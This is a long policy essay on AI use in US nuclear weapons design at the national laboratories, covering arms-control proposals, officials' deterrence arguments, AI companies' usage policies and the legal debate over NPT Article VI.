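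The appeal, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into "command, control, and launch systems". It also asks nuclear-armed states to "halt renewed arms racing", and governments and AI developers to show restraint in AI's "most destabilizing applications". A critic of the laboratories could argue that designing new warheads is one of those applications, but the participants did not say so, and it would be wrong to count them all as opponents of the work at Los Alamos.

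Specialists have reasons to concentrate on command and control. A mistake there could kill millions of people within an hour, whereas a new warhead takes years to develop. Diplomats can also build on the affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No two governments have made a similar statement about AI in warhead design.

Su and colleagues count design among the ways that AI can reduce nuclear risk. They note that AI already helps the United States to discover materials, optimise designs, and manufacture and monitor warheads, and argue that making AI reliable in such tasks will strengthen stability. They also cite OpenAI's work at Los Alamos as an example of a company helping to reduce nuclear danger. Their position is surprising in a report that defines arms race stability so clearly, because a reliable tool for improving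 warheads might worry a rival. They relied on a Department of Energy web page and a news report of OpenAI's announcement, and wrote before NNSA's administrator said publicly that the agency wanted weapons beyond the program of record.

Missile defence provides a closer parallel. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* considers what might happen if AI made military research and design much cheaper. Traditionally, an attacker can add a missile for less than the defender must spend to stop it. If the missile costs $1 million and the interceptor $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. A country with a lead in AI might reverse that ratio, and its rivals would then doubt that their missiles could get through. The danger here comes from faster engineering, not from the use of AI in launch decisions. The argument applies only partly to warhead research,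 because most warhead improvements do not threaten a rival's ability to retaliate in the way interceptors do.

### Scholars who see little new

Herbert Lin, the Stanford scholar who dismissed fears of a machine launching an attack, thinks AI in weapons work continues what the laboratories have long done. "AI is just another way of doing computers," Lin told Scientific American, so AI, like computers, can be applied to everything in weapons. He ranks the uses of AI from the benign, such as correcting the grammar of a policy memo, to the stupid, such as controlling a launch. The magazine put most of the Genesis Mission's nuclear projects between these extremes, but placed one nearer the frightening end. That project is meant to speed up work on modernized systems by tightening the handoff from warhead designers to the people who produce the weapons.

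Lin's view is a problem for anyone who objects to AI in particular, because the laboratories have bought faster computers since the 1940s and arms control survived. A critic must either object to those computers too, as some disarmament groups do, or show that AI speeds up the work so much that rivals will behave differently. But Lin does not claim that the work is harmless, and if AI can be applied to everything in weapons, it can be applied to new designs.

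The most direct treatment of warhead design is a short paper by Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who used to work on strategic stability for the Joint Staff. It appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a February meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Long expects that AI could speed up warhead design much as it could drug design. But a model needs data on how real weapons perform, and the United States has the largest collection. Russia, Britain and France might also benefit, so "the rich will get richer". Long calls AI a logical extension of stockpile stewardship, and thinks that without such data and investment in modelling, AI is unlikely to change how arsenals grow or how nuclear weapons spread.

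Long's conclusion applies mainly to countries that lack the data and the models. The United States has both, so the conclusion is less reassuring to anyone worried about competition among the largest powers. Long also names China as a possible exception, because it can afford the computers but has conducted far fewer tests than the United States or Russia. If China acquired comparable data or resumed full-scale testing, it might improve its designs much faster than either superpower did during the Cold War.

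This exception strengthens the security dilemma argument. If AI is most useful to states with many test results, it widens an American advantage that China could reduce by testing. AI would also help China learn more from each explosion. Long does not predict that China will test, and Chinese leaders would have to weigh the diplomatic consequences. But if China felt left behind, it would have a more specific reason to respond than a general fear of American computing.

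Others at the federation's meeting were also fairly relaxed about research. They listed eight uses of AI in nuclear systems and judged that the first, research on explosions, ageing and safety, may be less risky than uses such as advising on decisions, which could present extreme risks. They were mostly thinking of errors, so we cannot infer from their ranking whether a laboratory that makes no errors would alarm its rivals.

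### Proposed restraints

Most of the proposals would not cover the laboratories. In the editorial, Kimball recommends that military officials in nuclear-armed states report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check whether they follow best practice. The American laboratories belong to a civilian department and do not operate nuclear forces, so they could continue without reporting anything. In the speech to the laureates' meeting, Kimball proposed that governments report to a standing group of experts, but again about command and control. This builds on a United Nations resolution of December 2025 with the same scope. Kimball also wants automatic "firebreaks" to prevent AI from causing a launch or an escalation without human approval. These have no obvious counterpart in warhead design, where people already approve each stage.

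The Federation of American Scientists suggests that governments start with low-risk uses of AI, such as maintenance, and require a new review before a tool moves into more sensitive work. This could be a useful model, but as written it is meant to keep support tools from gradually being used in decisions about using nuclear weapons. At the laboratories, the concern is a gradual shift from maintaining old warheads to designing new ones, and a rule against that would have to be written separately.

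NTI has proposed that all nuclear-armed states carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. Isabelle Williams, a co-author of the 2025 study, argues in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that the risks extend beyond command and control. But these reviews look for ways a weapon might go off by accident or without authorisation, so a new warhead could pass one and still provoke a rival. The 2025 study recommends a national commission on nuclear security innovation and new programmes in which technology companies would work with the laboratories.

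Su and colleagues come closest to covering warhead design. They suggest safety and security standards for AI across the whole life cycle of a nuclear weapon, and national declarations of how governments plan to use AI in the nuclear field. They also want talks to go beyond command and control. A government could declare that it will use AI to maintain existing warheads but not to create new types. Rivals could not verify this directly, because inspectors would need access to some of the most secret computers in the world. The NPT also forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, which rules out showing designs to an ordinary international team.

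A declaration would give rivals something to compare with visible events, such as budgets, flight tests and factory construction. It would have to promise restraint to be of much use. Brandon Williams, NNSA's administrator, has already been unusually open about using AI for weapons, but he disclosed a wish to produce better designs faster. Officials reply that a capable laboratory deters rivals from racing.

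Companies could also set limits. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that frontier AI companies can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. The Rome appeal calls on developers to publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour. If developers did this for the specially configured model at the laboratories, outsiders would at least learn which kinds of weapons work its supplier had agreed to support.

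NIPP, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, rejects the whole approach. It argues that treaties designed to count and cap weapons do not suit a general-purpose capability like AI. It also warns that a slowdown would help China, which is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them. The scholars who fear a security dilemma agree that AI gives treaties nothing to count, but they see this as a reason to talk rather than compete.

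It may be more practical to limit things outside the laboratory that other states can see. Kimball proposes that the five nuclear-weapon states freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers, which are fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States, about 550 for China (including empty silos) and about 96 for Britain and France together. Each country could check the others largely by satellite. A freeze would not stop anyone from designing a better warhead, but it would limit how many missiles and bombers could carry it. It could also push states to compete by improving their weapons instead of adding launchers. After the United States and the Soviet Union froze their missile launchers in 1972, they spent much of the decade fitting more warheads onto each missile.

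Kimball also calls on states not to resume nuclear explosive tests. This proposal may affect AI-assisted design more than the others would, though it was not about AI. Seismometers can detect all but very small underground explosions, so rivals can check compliance without entering a laboratory. Without new tests, American designers have to stay fairly close to what past tests showed, or accept more doubt about whether a weapon will work. China would not get the test data that, according to Long, could make AI most useful to it.

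## What laboratory and company officials reply

Officials who run the American weapons programme think the United States has already tried restraint. Williams (2026), in *Remarks at SW21*, told an April symposium hosted by the weapons laboratories that only the United States had taken a long pause in modernization after the Cold War. He argued that presidents of both parties had offered to reduce the role of nuclear weapons and that rivals had declined. Salem (2026), in *NNSA shifting to a “culture of urgency” and “production mindset”*, reported that Williams had earlier called it "ideologically naive" to ignore how quickly the strategic situation was changing.

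The American half of this history is largely right. The United States has not fielded a newly designed warhead since about 1990, while China's arsenal has at least doubled since 2020. But Russia attributes its new weapons to the US withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that limited missile defences, so each side can accuse the other of moving first.

Officials want to modernize for the sake of deterrence, the idea that a country will not attack if it expects to lose more than it gains. In *Nuclear Security in the 21st Century*, Los Alamos director Mason (2026) said nuclear weapons are in use every day and credited them with preventing events such as a Soviet tank invasion of West Germany. He said the threat has to be real: "This is not liar's poker." By this reasoning, a laboratory that let its warheads decay might invite the war that abolitionists want to prevent. Mason also argued that abolition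 wouldn't end the danger. The Manhattan Project built a bomb in about two and a half years with 1940s technology, so a world without nuclear weapons would still have to watch for someone making them again.

Nobody can test whether an invasion would have come during the Cold War if there had been no nuclear weapons. Mason also credited arms control and the people who worked hard to manage the risks, and he is less confident about the present. He explained that the balance between two rivals is stable once each has enough weapons to strike back after a surprise attack, but that each of three rivals may want enough to deter the other two together, in case they collude or one takes advantage of a war. The three cannot all achieve that at once, which Mason called an unsolved problem. It gives American officials a reason to want better weapons, but countries acting on such reasons can start an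 arms race.

### A "capabilities race"

In the September essay, Williams wrote that the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, centred on advanced science and manufacturing, rather than an arms race. He rejected any comparison with Cold War buildups. The American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 31,000 in 1967, and no comparable growth is happening now. According to Mason, the modernization programme has not increased the number of warheads. It began in 2010 as part of a bargain in which the Senate approved New START and the government promised to replace ageing weapons one for one.

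That bargain is good evidence that modernization and arms control can go together. Senators who cared more about the weapons than the treaty voted for both, and opponents of all modernization have to explain how else the treaty would have won the necessary two-thirds majority. But New START has expired and modernization continues, so only the laboratories' half of the bargain remains. Mason acknowledged that the numbers may now change too.

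The word "capabilities" does little to address the concerns of arms control scholars, who worry about a race to improve weapons, because a race in the science and manufacture of warheads is hard to distinguish from one. In the April speech, Williams also said that "more, different, and better" capabilities were clearly needed, particularly for regional conflicts. He denied that the country was repeating the arms race of the 1950s and 1960s, but said it had "no choice" but to counter its rivals' ambitions as long as they kept expanding their arsenals. That policy may be sound, but it means answering weapons with weapons, which people usually call tit for tat.

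A defender could say that the United States would be willing to stop if its rivals did, so the competition differs from one that both sides want to win. Russian and Chinese officials say much the same about their own weapons.

### Speed as a deterrent

Williams's main argument for speed in the essay is that rivals have less reason to seek an advantage with novel weapons if the United States can quickly field weapons tailored to a new threat.

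Suppose Russia is considering a new weapon for a regional war, and the United States has no good way to counter it. The B61-12 bomb took 13 years, from the programme's start in 2008 to the first finished bomb in 2021. If an American counter took that long, Russia would have a long advantage. If it took four years, the advantage might end before Russia had deployed many of the weapons, and Russian officials might decide to spend the money on something else. The United States would not have to build the counter, as long as Russia believed it could.

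NNSA created a Rapid Capabilities Team in 2025 to achieve this speed. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Rapid Capabilities*, the team wants to field new weapons in three to five years instead of ten, and is assessing several new concepts with the Pentagon. Williams compared the team to the "Skunk Works", the Lockheed division known for building secret aircraft quickly. He blamed the slow pace of earlier programmes on a "stewardship mindset", not on the staff. He called AI central to NNSA's future and said the agency would spend $600 million on it in 2026.

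This argument is strongest for weapons that are designed but never built. Williams also said the team aims to provide two new nuclear capabilities by 2028, and a rival would have to respond to those weapons whatever it thought of the speed. The argument also assumes that rivals build novel weapons to gain an advantage. A country that builds them because it fears losing its ability to retaliate may want them more when American designers speed up. Whether Russia and China are discouraged depends on how they interpret American intentions.

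OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026) records the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore making a related case at a company event in June. Intelligence analysts learn about a rival's new weapon partly from the research that precedes it. If AI allows foreign scientists to skip some of that research, analysts will have fewer clues. The panel concluded that the best way to avoid surprise is to push AI as hard as possible at home and so learn what others might be able to do. A Chinese laboratory director could sincerely make the same argument, in which case each country would be speeding up because the other might.

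The panel also thought that impressive science has "tremendous deterrent value". When Livermore achieved fusion ignition with its lasers, it showed the world how well American scientists understand the physics of nuclear weapons, without revealing anything about a particular weapon. One speaker said that foreigners "can connect the dots". But a planner in Beijing may respond either by being cautious or by building more missiles.

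### Safer warheads without nuclear tests

The Los Alamos officials who spoke to Vox talked more about safety and reliability than about rivals. Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director for weapons, said the staff are not building Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He said they build the weapons "not to do something stupid".

Even people who want to eliminate nuclear warheads have reason to welcome Mike Lang's idea of using AI to find an explosive that does not react when dropped. It would make accidents like those at Palomares and Thule less dangerous. In 1966 an American bomber broke up over Palomares, in Spain, and the conventional explosive in two of its hydrogen bombs went off when they hit the ground. There was no nuclear explosion, but plutonium spread over farmland. Much the same happened two years later near Thule, in Greenland. The United States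 already has fairly insensitive explosives, but they take up more room for the same energy, and the Navy's present missile warheads still use a more sensitive kind. Lang also hoped to eliminate toxic ingredients, which would protect the workers who handle them.

Lang disliked hearing the competition with China to develop AI called an arms race, but he was not talking about competition in nuclear weapons. He preferred to compare today's research with the way the Manhattan Project gave scientists from many disciplines a common goal. That comparison may not reassure critics, since the project's goal was to build an atomic bomb.

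Officials also argue that better computing makes nuclear tests unnecessary. Webster remembered the computers of the 1980s as "extremely primitive" and no substitute for an explosion. David Beck, who now runs NNSA's weapons programmes, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in writing as a nominee in October 2025 that modern computing and experiments help NNSA to develop the future stockpile "without the need for underground nuclear explosive testing" (*Advance Policy Questions for David Beck*). He also said that the United States can keep its present warheads safe and reliable without tests.

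Supporters of the CTBT should take this argument seriously. If the laboratories lost confidence in their simulations, officials would face pressure to conduct a test, and an American test would probably lead Russia and China to test too. AI that made the simulations more trustworthy would reduce that pressure. But Beck was also talking about future weapons, and better simulations may tempt designers to move further from the designs that the laboratories tested.

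Mason acknowledged that AI models make mistakes and reproduce any bias in their data, but said the laboratories have never simply trusted a computer. He said they check their simulations against experiments to make sure the simulations "aren't just video games", and would do the same with AI. These checks should catch many errors, but for a new design, only a nuclear test can check the whole warhead at once.

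Beck's answers also show how widely NNSA expects to use AI. He listed materials discovery, design optimization and advanced manufacturing, and wrote that AI could give the agency "a continued advantage over U.S. adversaries" in designing and making nuclear weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he had disclosed the use of AI to maintain and modernize every current warhead in the stockpile. In a less specific answer to the committee's question about AI, he wrote that he understood NNSA to be "already leveraging" AI in its missions and expected it to become "an indispensable tool".

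### Human decisions and isolated machines

Williams's distinction between designing warheads and deciding to use them addresses the fear that a machine will start a war. Mason accepts the distinction and says that the laboratories have no part in decisions to use or deploy the weapons. He expects AI to be "a very capable assistant" to people who still rely on their own judgement. In NNSA's announcement of the Aires Tide test vehicle, Williams promised to keep human judgement "firmly at the center".

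But designers influence the decision indirectly by determining which weapons a president can choose from. Williams wants weapons that are "prompt, precise, and proportional". A president with only very powerful warheads might rule out using one against a military base near a city, but might see a smaller, more accurate weapon as a reasonable option.

Mason finds it strange that anyone would object to a weapon that is more accurate and less powerful, since fewer bystanders would die. He thinks a militarily effective weapon is also a better deterrent. He said that using any nuclear weapon would transform a conflict, so no leader would ever find it easy to decide to use one. He may be right, but there is very little evidence about how leaders would behave, because only one country has used nuclear weapons in war, and no other country had any at the time.

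Williams also points to the computers' isolation and writes in the essay that nobody can simply tell an AI model to design a nuclear weapon and expect a useful result. Isolation answers fears of leaks and theft well, but it does not reassure a rival who fears the warheads themselves.

Isolation also slows the laboratories down. Panelists at the OpenAI event complained that they buy smart machines, remove the parts that communicate, and then cannot get the data off them. GovCIO's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster* reports that Williams warned in June that agencies that build their own "silos" for security reasons end up in "the backwaters". He said that industry spends so much more on AI than the government does that the government can no longer set the pace or the terms.

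Praising isolated computers while warning against silos is not necessarily a contradiction, because NNSA can bring commercial software inside its own secure network, as it is doing with Amazon's cloud system. Staff then have to carry in each new model and check it. Isolation also offers little protection against people who are allowed to use the computers. Amazon's chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, said at the same event as Williams that people are a bigger threat than machines, because foreign spies rely on stolen identities and insiders.

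### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI describes its nuclear work with the laboratories as a way to reduce the risk of war and secure nuclear materials and weapons. In January 2025, OpenAI called this use of its models "highly consequential" and said that supporting it was part of the company's commitment to national security.

OpenAI promised a selective review of use cases and consultations on AI safety from its researchers who hold security clearances. It committed those researchers only to the consultations, not to approving each use. It did not say who would conduct the review, what kinds of work would fail it, or whether the company could refuse a request. Such a review could still be useful, because a reviewer can ask whether a project is about guarding plutonium or designing a warhead without seeing a model's secret outputs.

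Jason Pruet directed the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos when the laboratory announced its agreement with OpenAI, and he later joined the company. In March 2025, *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025) reported that he had seen AI as just another valuable tool five years earlier, but now considered it a fundamental shift in how scientists approach problems and make discoveries.

Some officials tell critics that AI is only a better kind of computing. Alex Scheinker, a physicist at Los Alamos, told Vox that "it's just more math", and a speaker on the June panel called AI a natural extension of computing. Pruet's view is hard to reconcile with that reply, because it implies that the laboratories have acquired something new, which would give rivals more reason to pay attention to it.

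Neither Kimball nor Clarke reported what Pruet said on the panel at the Nobel laureates' meeting in July 2026. His presence suggests that OpenAI is willing to discuss the subject with critics, but it doesn't indicate which uses the company would refuse.

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, visited Los Alamos in August 2025 and said of scientific breakthroughs that "what once took years could happen in months", according to NNSA (2025). Williams hopes for a similar speed-up in work on warheads.

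The company also knows roughly what its partners do. At its June event, a speaker presented URSA, a system of AI agents that the speaker said "we've developed" for science. It surveys the literature, proposes designs for an explosive charge, tests them with quick approximate simulations, and improves them so that the explosion's jet penetrates further. The speaker said the charge could be used for mining, and added, "Given this environment, that's what I'll say that it's for."

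### Company rules and employee protests

AI companies' published rules for ordinary customers are fairly strict about weapons. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024 but still forbade customers to develop weapons. In June 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that allowed selected government agencies to analyse foreign intelligence but kept the ban on designing weapons. Google, by contrast, revised its principles in February 2025 to remove a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons.

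A supplier's government contract can differ from its published rules. The special guardrails on the model behind Aires Tide suggest that at least one supplier has agreed to let the laboratories ask questions that the public cannot. A defender would say this is not hypocritical, because the ordinary rule is meant to stop customers from building a bomb, and the American government already has thousands of bombs and employs experts to look after them.

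The rules are harder to apply when a company allows some nuclear work and forbids the rest. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA teams up with AI company* (2025) reported Anthropic's work with NNSA on detecting misuse of nuclear knowledge, which a ban on weapons design would clearly allow. If Livermore's staff used Claude to study how an explosive ages, the ban might or might not apply, depending on what the laboratory did with the results.

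Defenders of working with the laboratories can cite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, although it was not about warheads. The dispute ended with OpenAI and other firms taking over the military work, according to Liang (2026). Defenders can argue from this that a company that leaves loses its influence and the customer finds another supplier.

AI companies at least expect to have some influence. Anderson, Keating and Patja (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating*, recount a joke by Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI to analyse drone footage and find targets. Shanahan said that if the Pentagon asked a traditional contractor for a Death Star, the contractor would ask how big. AI companies, by contrast, have their own ideas about how customers should use their products. The June panel similarly described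 them as peers, closer to university partners than to suppliers. As peers, they would be better placed than contractors to refuse a project, but would also have less excuse for not asking about its purpose.

Project Maven also provoked the best-known employee protest against military AI. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against it in 2018, and the company let its contract lapse. Clarke reported that over 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed a statement in July 2026 about the danger of automating AI research, but they were worried about losing control of AI, not about what governments do with it.

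Disarmament leaders have begun to appeal directly to engineers and researchers at frontier AI companies. On 7 December 2026, Philip Webber, Ira Helfand and more than 40 leaders from ICAN, IPPNW and other groups published an open letter to them in The Nation (Webber 2026). The magazine illustrated it with a photograph of Joseph Rotblat, the only physicist to leave the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. The letter is an appeal from outside the companies, so it does not show that anyone inside them objects to the laboratories' work.

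### Whether both accounts can be true

OpenAI talks about reducing the risk of nuclear war, while Williams talks about better warhead designs and weapons beyond the program of record. A defender would say that OpenAI is describing the purpose and Williams the means. Williams believes that nuclear weapons have prevented war between the great powers since 1945. They can keep doing so only if rivals think that American weapons would work and would suit the conflict at hand. Mason says that the present stockpile is superbly designed to counter the Soviet Union of the 1980s, and that the world has changed. On this view, a scientist who designs a more suitable warhead is reducing the risk of war, and a company that helps has no reason to conceal its work.

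The two statements are therefore consistent for anyone who accepts this theory of deterrence. But the theory makes OpenAI's promise almost meaningless, because if better warheads reduce the risk of war, then nearly every warhead project does, and a selective review would reject few of them. The promise is meaningful only if OpenAI intended to exclude some kinds of weapons work.

Another possible defence is that OpenAI described its customer accurately in January 2025 and the customer then changed. OpenAI made its statement ten months before the Genesis Mission began, and before Williams took over NNSA. Williams has since declared that "the era of primarily emphasizing Stockpile Stewardship is over".

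Mason's account weakens this defence. He explained that stewardship meant no new weapons, by design, and implied that the United States would do nothing provocative with its stockpile. But he said that the laboratories had been moving away from stewardship for years, under several presidents, and that Los Alamos is now designing the W93, a new warhead for submarine missiles. A careful supplier could have known this in January 2025. His remarks also raise doubts about the University of Michigan's assurance that weapons research at its computing centre will be stewardship of the existing stockpile.

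OpenAI's model may also have had little to do with new weapons. Williams didn't name the supplier of the model used for Aires Tide, but he wrote that the designers used Venado, where OpenAI's models run, and Livermore's El Capitan. He also linked the words "classified computers" to Vox's article about OpenAI and Los Alamos. This suggests that the model was OpenAI's but doesn't prove it. Aires Tide is also a test vehicle, not a warhead, so a reviewer who would have rejected a new warhead might have approved it.

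OpenAI could clear up much of this without revealing secrets by saying whether its review allows work on new warhead designs or only on existing warheads, and whether it has ever rejected a project. If the company accepts the deterrence argument, it would lose little by acknowledging any work on new designs, since NNSA's administrator has already said publicly that he wants AI for that purpose.

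## Whether improving warheads with AI conflicts with the treaties

No treaty the United States has joined expressly forbids it to improve its warheads, with AI or otherwise. The TPNW would forbid this, but it binds only countries that join. Critics therefore rely mainly on Article VI of the NPT. American officials accept that Article VI is binding but think it requires much less than critics claim.

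### The wording of Article VI

Article VI is a single sentence in which each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to achieve nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. "General and complete disarmament", a common phrase in 1960s diplomacy, meant a world in which countries kept only the forces they needed for internal order and peacekeeping. The duty applies to all parties, including those without nuclear weapons.

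Good faith requires more than attending meetings. In a 1969 case about dividing the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that negotiations must be meaningful, which they are not if a party insists on its own position without considering any change to it. A government that proposed talks only because it expected a refusal would fail this test, but the failure would be hard to prove because it depends on the government's motives.

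Article VI of the Nonproliferation Treaty applies the phrase "at an early date" to ending the nuclear arms race but not to disarmament, so the negotiators treated ending the race as more urgent. This helps critics of AI in the laboratories, who object largely to competition. But the negotiators never defined a nuclear arms race. If the term covers only growing numbers of weapons, the United States left the race long ago, since it has fewer than 4,000 warheads, a small fraction of its Cold War peak. If the term also covers better weapons, all five nuclear-weapon states may be in an arms race.

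NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, prefers the term "capabilities race", and the choice of words has some legal importance. Some American allies have used the term "arms race": Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Poland were among the twelve countries behind the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026). The *Recommendations* listed "a new arms race" among the rising nuclear risks but did not name the countries involved.

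The treaty's negotiating history offers support to both sides. In 1967 Mexico proposed an article that would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on measures including a ban on tests, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons and the elimination of stockpiles. The United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote the main drafts, left these measures out of Article VI. The preamble expresses only a hope that manufacture will end and stockpiles will be eliminated. But in August 1968, weeks after the treaty opened for signature, the disarmament committee in Geneva adopted an agenda with a heading copied from Article VI, and listed an end to testing and manufacture under it. The negotiators evidently considered warhead manufacture a proper subject for the talks, though they had declined to promise that it would stop.

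### The broad reading

Supporters of a demanding reading of Article VI start with a 1996 advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The UN General Assembly had asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The judges split evenly on part of that question, but they agreed unanimously that states must pursue and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. The court called this an obligation to achieve a precise result. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026) relied on the opinion to reject an American diplomat's claim that the NPT is not a disarmament treaty.

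The court did not consider whether a state may improve its weapons in the meantime. To argue from the opinion that better warheads are banned, critics must also assume that a state obliged to reach a result must not make that result harder to reach. This principle is reasonable, but people can disagree about whether a particular warhead makes disarmament harder.

Critics also cite promises that the parties made at their review conferences. In 1995, at the end of the treaty's initial 25-year term, the parties extended it indefinitely. As part of the same package, the nuclear-weapon states promised a "determined pursuit" of reductions with elimination as the ultimate goal. In 2000 those states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and the conference agreed that disarmament should be irreversible and that nuclear weapons should have a smaller role in security policies.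 The parties reaffirmed these commitments in 2010, in a plan with 64 actions.

In 2010, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including all five nuclear-weapon states, agreed by consensus to a sentence that bears directly on the weapons laboratories. It recognized that countries without nuclear weapons have "legitimate interests" in seeing the nuclear-weapon states constrain the qualitative improvement of their weapons and stop developing advanced new types. The diplomats would have understood that this recognition did not commit the nuclear-weapon states to satisfying those interests.

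Whether any of this is law depends on how lawyers treat later agreements about a treaty's meaning, which they usually use to help interpret the treaty. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a decision at a conference of the parties can count as such an agreement if it expresses a shared view of what the treaty means. The 1995 package has the best claim, because countries without nuclear weapons gave up the option of letting the treaty expire and expected something in return.

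The boldest version of the broad reading came from two British lawyers, Rabinder Singh and Christine Chinkin, who advised the campaign group Peacerights in 2005. Britain was considering replacing Trident, its system of submarines and nuclear missiles. They concluded that a replacement would probably breach Article VI. They argued that the promise to disarm was essential to the bargain that persuaded other countries to give up nuclear weapons. In their view, a government that commits itself to a new system for decades rules out the result it is supposed to be negotiating for, so it cannot be negotiating in good faith. They thought the breach would be "material", which in treaty law means serious enough for other parties to consider suspending their own obligations.

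The British government rejected this argument in December 2006, saying that Article VI sets no timetable for disarmament and does not forbid a state from renewing what it already has. In March 2007, Parliament voted to go ahead with the renewal.

A weakness of Singh and Chinkin's argument is that governments can agree to eliminate new weapons. Some of the American missiles that the 1987 treaty eliminated had been in Europe for less than four years. Singh and Chinkin's reasoning also doesn't depend on the new system being better than the old one. Applied strictly, it would rule out an exact copy of an ageing warhead, which even the American groups that promote curatorship would accept while the stockpile shrinks.

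### The narrow reading

Christopher Ford, then the US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, made the fullest case for the other side in a 2007 article, *Debating Disarmament*. He argued that Article VI should be read literally. States promised to pursue negotiations, and no state can promise that others will agree. Several governments asked for specific disarmament measures in Article VI during the treaty negotiations but did not get them, so it would be odd to read those measures into it later. Article VI does not mention upgrades.

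Ford gave the 1996 opinion little weight. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and the General Assembly had asked about using nuclear weapons, not about Article VI. He regarded the conference documents as political commitments. Amending the NPT requires the agreement of all five nuclear-weapon states and ratification by a majority of parties. If diplomats could create new legal duties by agreeing on a final document, the amendment procedure would have little purpose.

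The 2000 commitments illustrate his point. One of them called for preserving the treaty that limited missile defences, and the United States withdrew from that treaty two years later, as its terms allowed. American negotiators in 2000 are very unlikely to have thought they were giving up the legal right to leave.

Supporters of the narrow reading also point out that the preamble links disarmament to "the easing of international tension", and they argue that a government may reasonably maintain its weapons until relations improve. Many countries reject this. At the 2026 conference, Brazil responded to claims that the political climate was unfavourable by saying that political decisions can change it and that there is no "perfect political context", as Reaching Critical Will reported. Brazil is right about this, but it doesn't follow that Article VI forbids a better warhead. The narrow reading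 fits the text more closely on that point.

Officials less often mention that if Article VI imposes only a duty to negotiate, a nuclear-weapon state must be negotiating, or at least trying to. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, wrote that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating to limit or reduce their arsenals, and that none of the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty "can credibly claim" to comply with Article VI. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, American officials could defend warhead modernization by pointing to a treaty they had just negotiated, but they can no longer do so.

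The United States replies that it has proposed talks among all five on strategic stability, transparency and nuclear testing, and that China is the obstacle. China told the conference it had no interest in the proposal, which it called an attempt to shift responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal. (By most estimates, Russia's arsenal is slightly larger than the American one.) State Department officials say they have also held quiet mid-level talks. But Kimball (2026) noted that Russia had offered to keep observing New START's central limits after the treaty expired, and that President Trump did not respond. Talks about transparency may eventually lead to disarmament measures, but they are still far from negotiations on such measures.

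### Why no court has settled the question

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States conducted 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, sought a ruling by filing cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The other six would have had to agree to appear, and none did.

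Of the three cases, only the British one could have answered the question about warheads, because India and Pakistan are outside the NPT. The Marshall Islands argued that Britain had breached Article VI both by failing to negotiate and by improving its nuclear forces. But in October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without considering whether any of the governments had broken the law. The court can only decide an existing dispute, and it held that the Marshall Islands had not made its complaint clear enough before suing for the three governments to know they were in one. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it.

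Another country could avoid this mistake by sending a letter of complaint first, but there are few governments it could sue. Since 2017, Britain has excluded cases about nuclear disarmament from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction unless the other four nuclear-weapon states in the NPT also take part. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s.

The Marshall Islands also sued in American courts. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that American judges cannot enforce Article VI, because the treaty leaves it to the president and Congress to carry out. This is why people living near the Livermore laboratory rely on environmental law.

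The General Assembly could still ask the International Court of Justice for another advisory opinion, this time on whether Article VI limits the improvement of nuclear weapons. The request would need only a vote in the Assembly, where the nuclear-armed states have no veto. The opinion would not bind those states, but they could no longer argue that the court had answered a different question.

### Three uses of AI

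Under either reading, whether a warhead breaches Article VI depends on the weapon and what the government intends to do with it. If a warhead designed with the help of an AI model breaches the article, the same warhead designed without AI would breach it too.

Suppose first that a Los Alamos physicist uses a model to predict how a plutonium pit will have aged after 80 years. The narrow reading clearly permits this. Most supporters of the broad reading should permit it too, since the promises of 2000 and 2010 assume that weapons will exist while governments negotiate their elimination, and nobody benefits if those weapons become unpredictable. The study might even help the critics, because the case for making new pits would be weaker if the old ones turned out to last longer than expected. Under Singh and Chinkin's reasoning, the study would be a problem only if the government used it to justify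 keeping the weapons indefinitely.

Using AI to make an existing warhead cheaper to build is harder to judge. AI might reduce the number of rejected castings or speed up inspection without changing what the finished warhead does. The narrow reading permits this as well. On the broad reading, it depends on what the government does with the savings. Only the strictest critics would call it a breach to replace old warheads one for one, but building more warheads because they cost less would add to an arms race in the most familiar sense.

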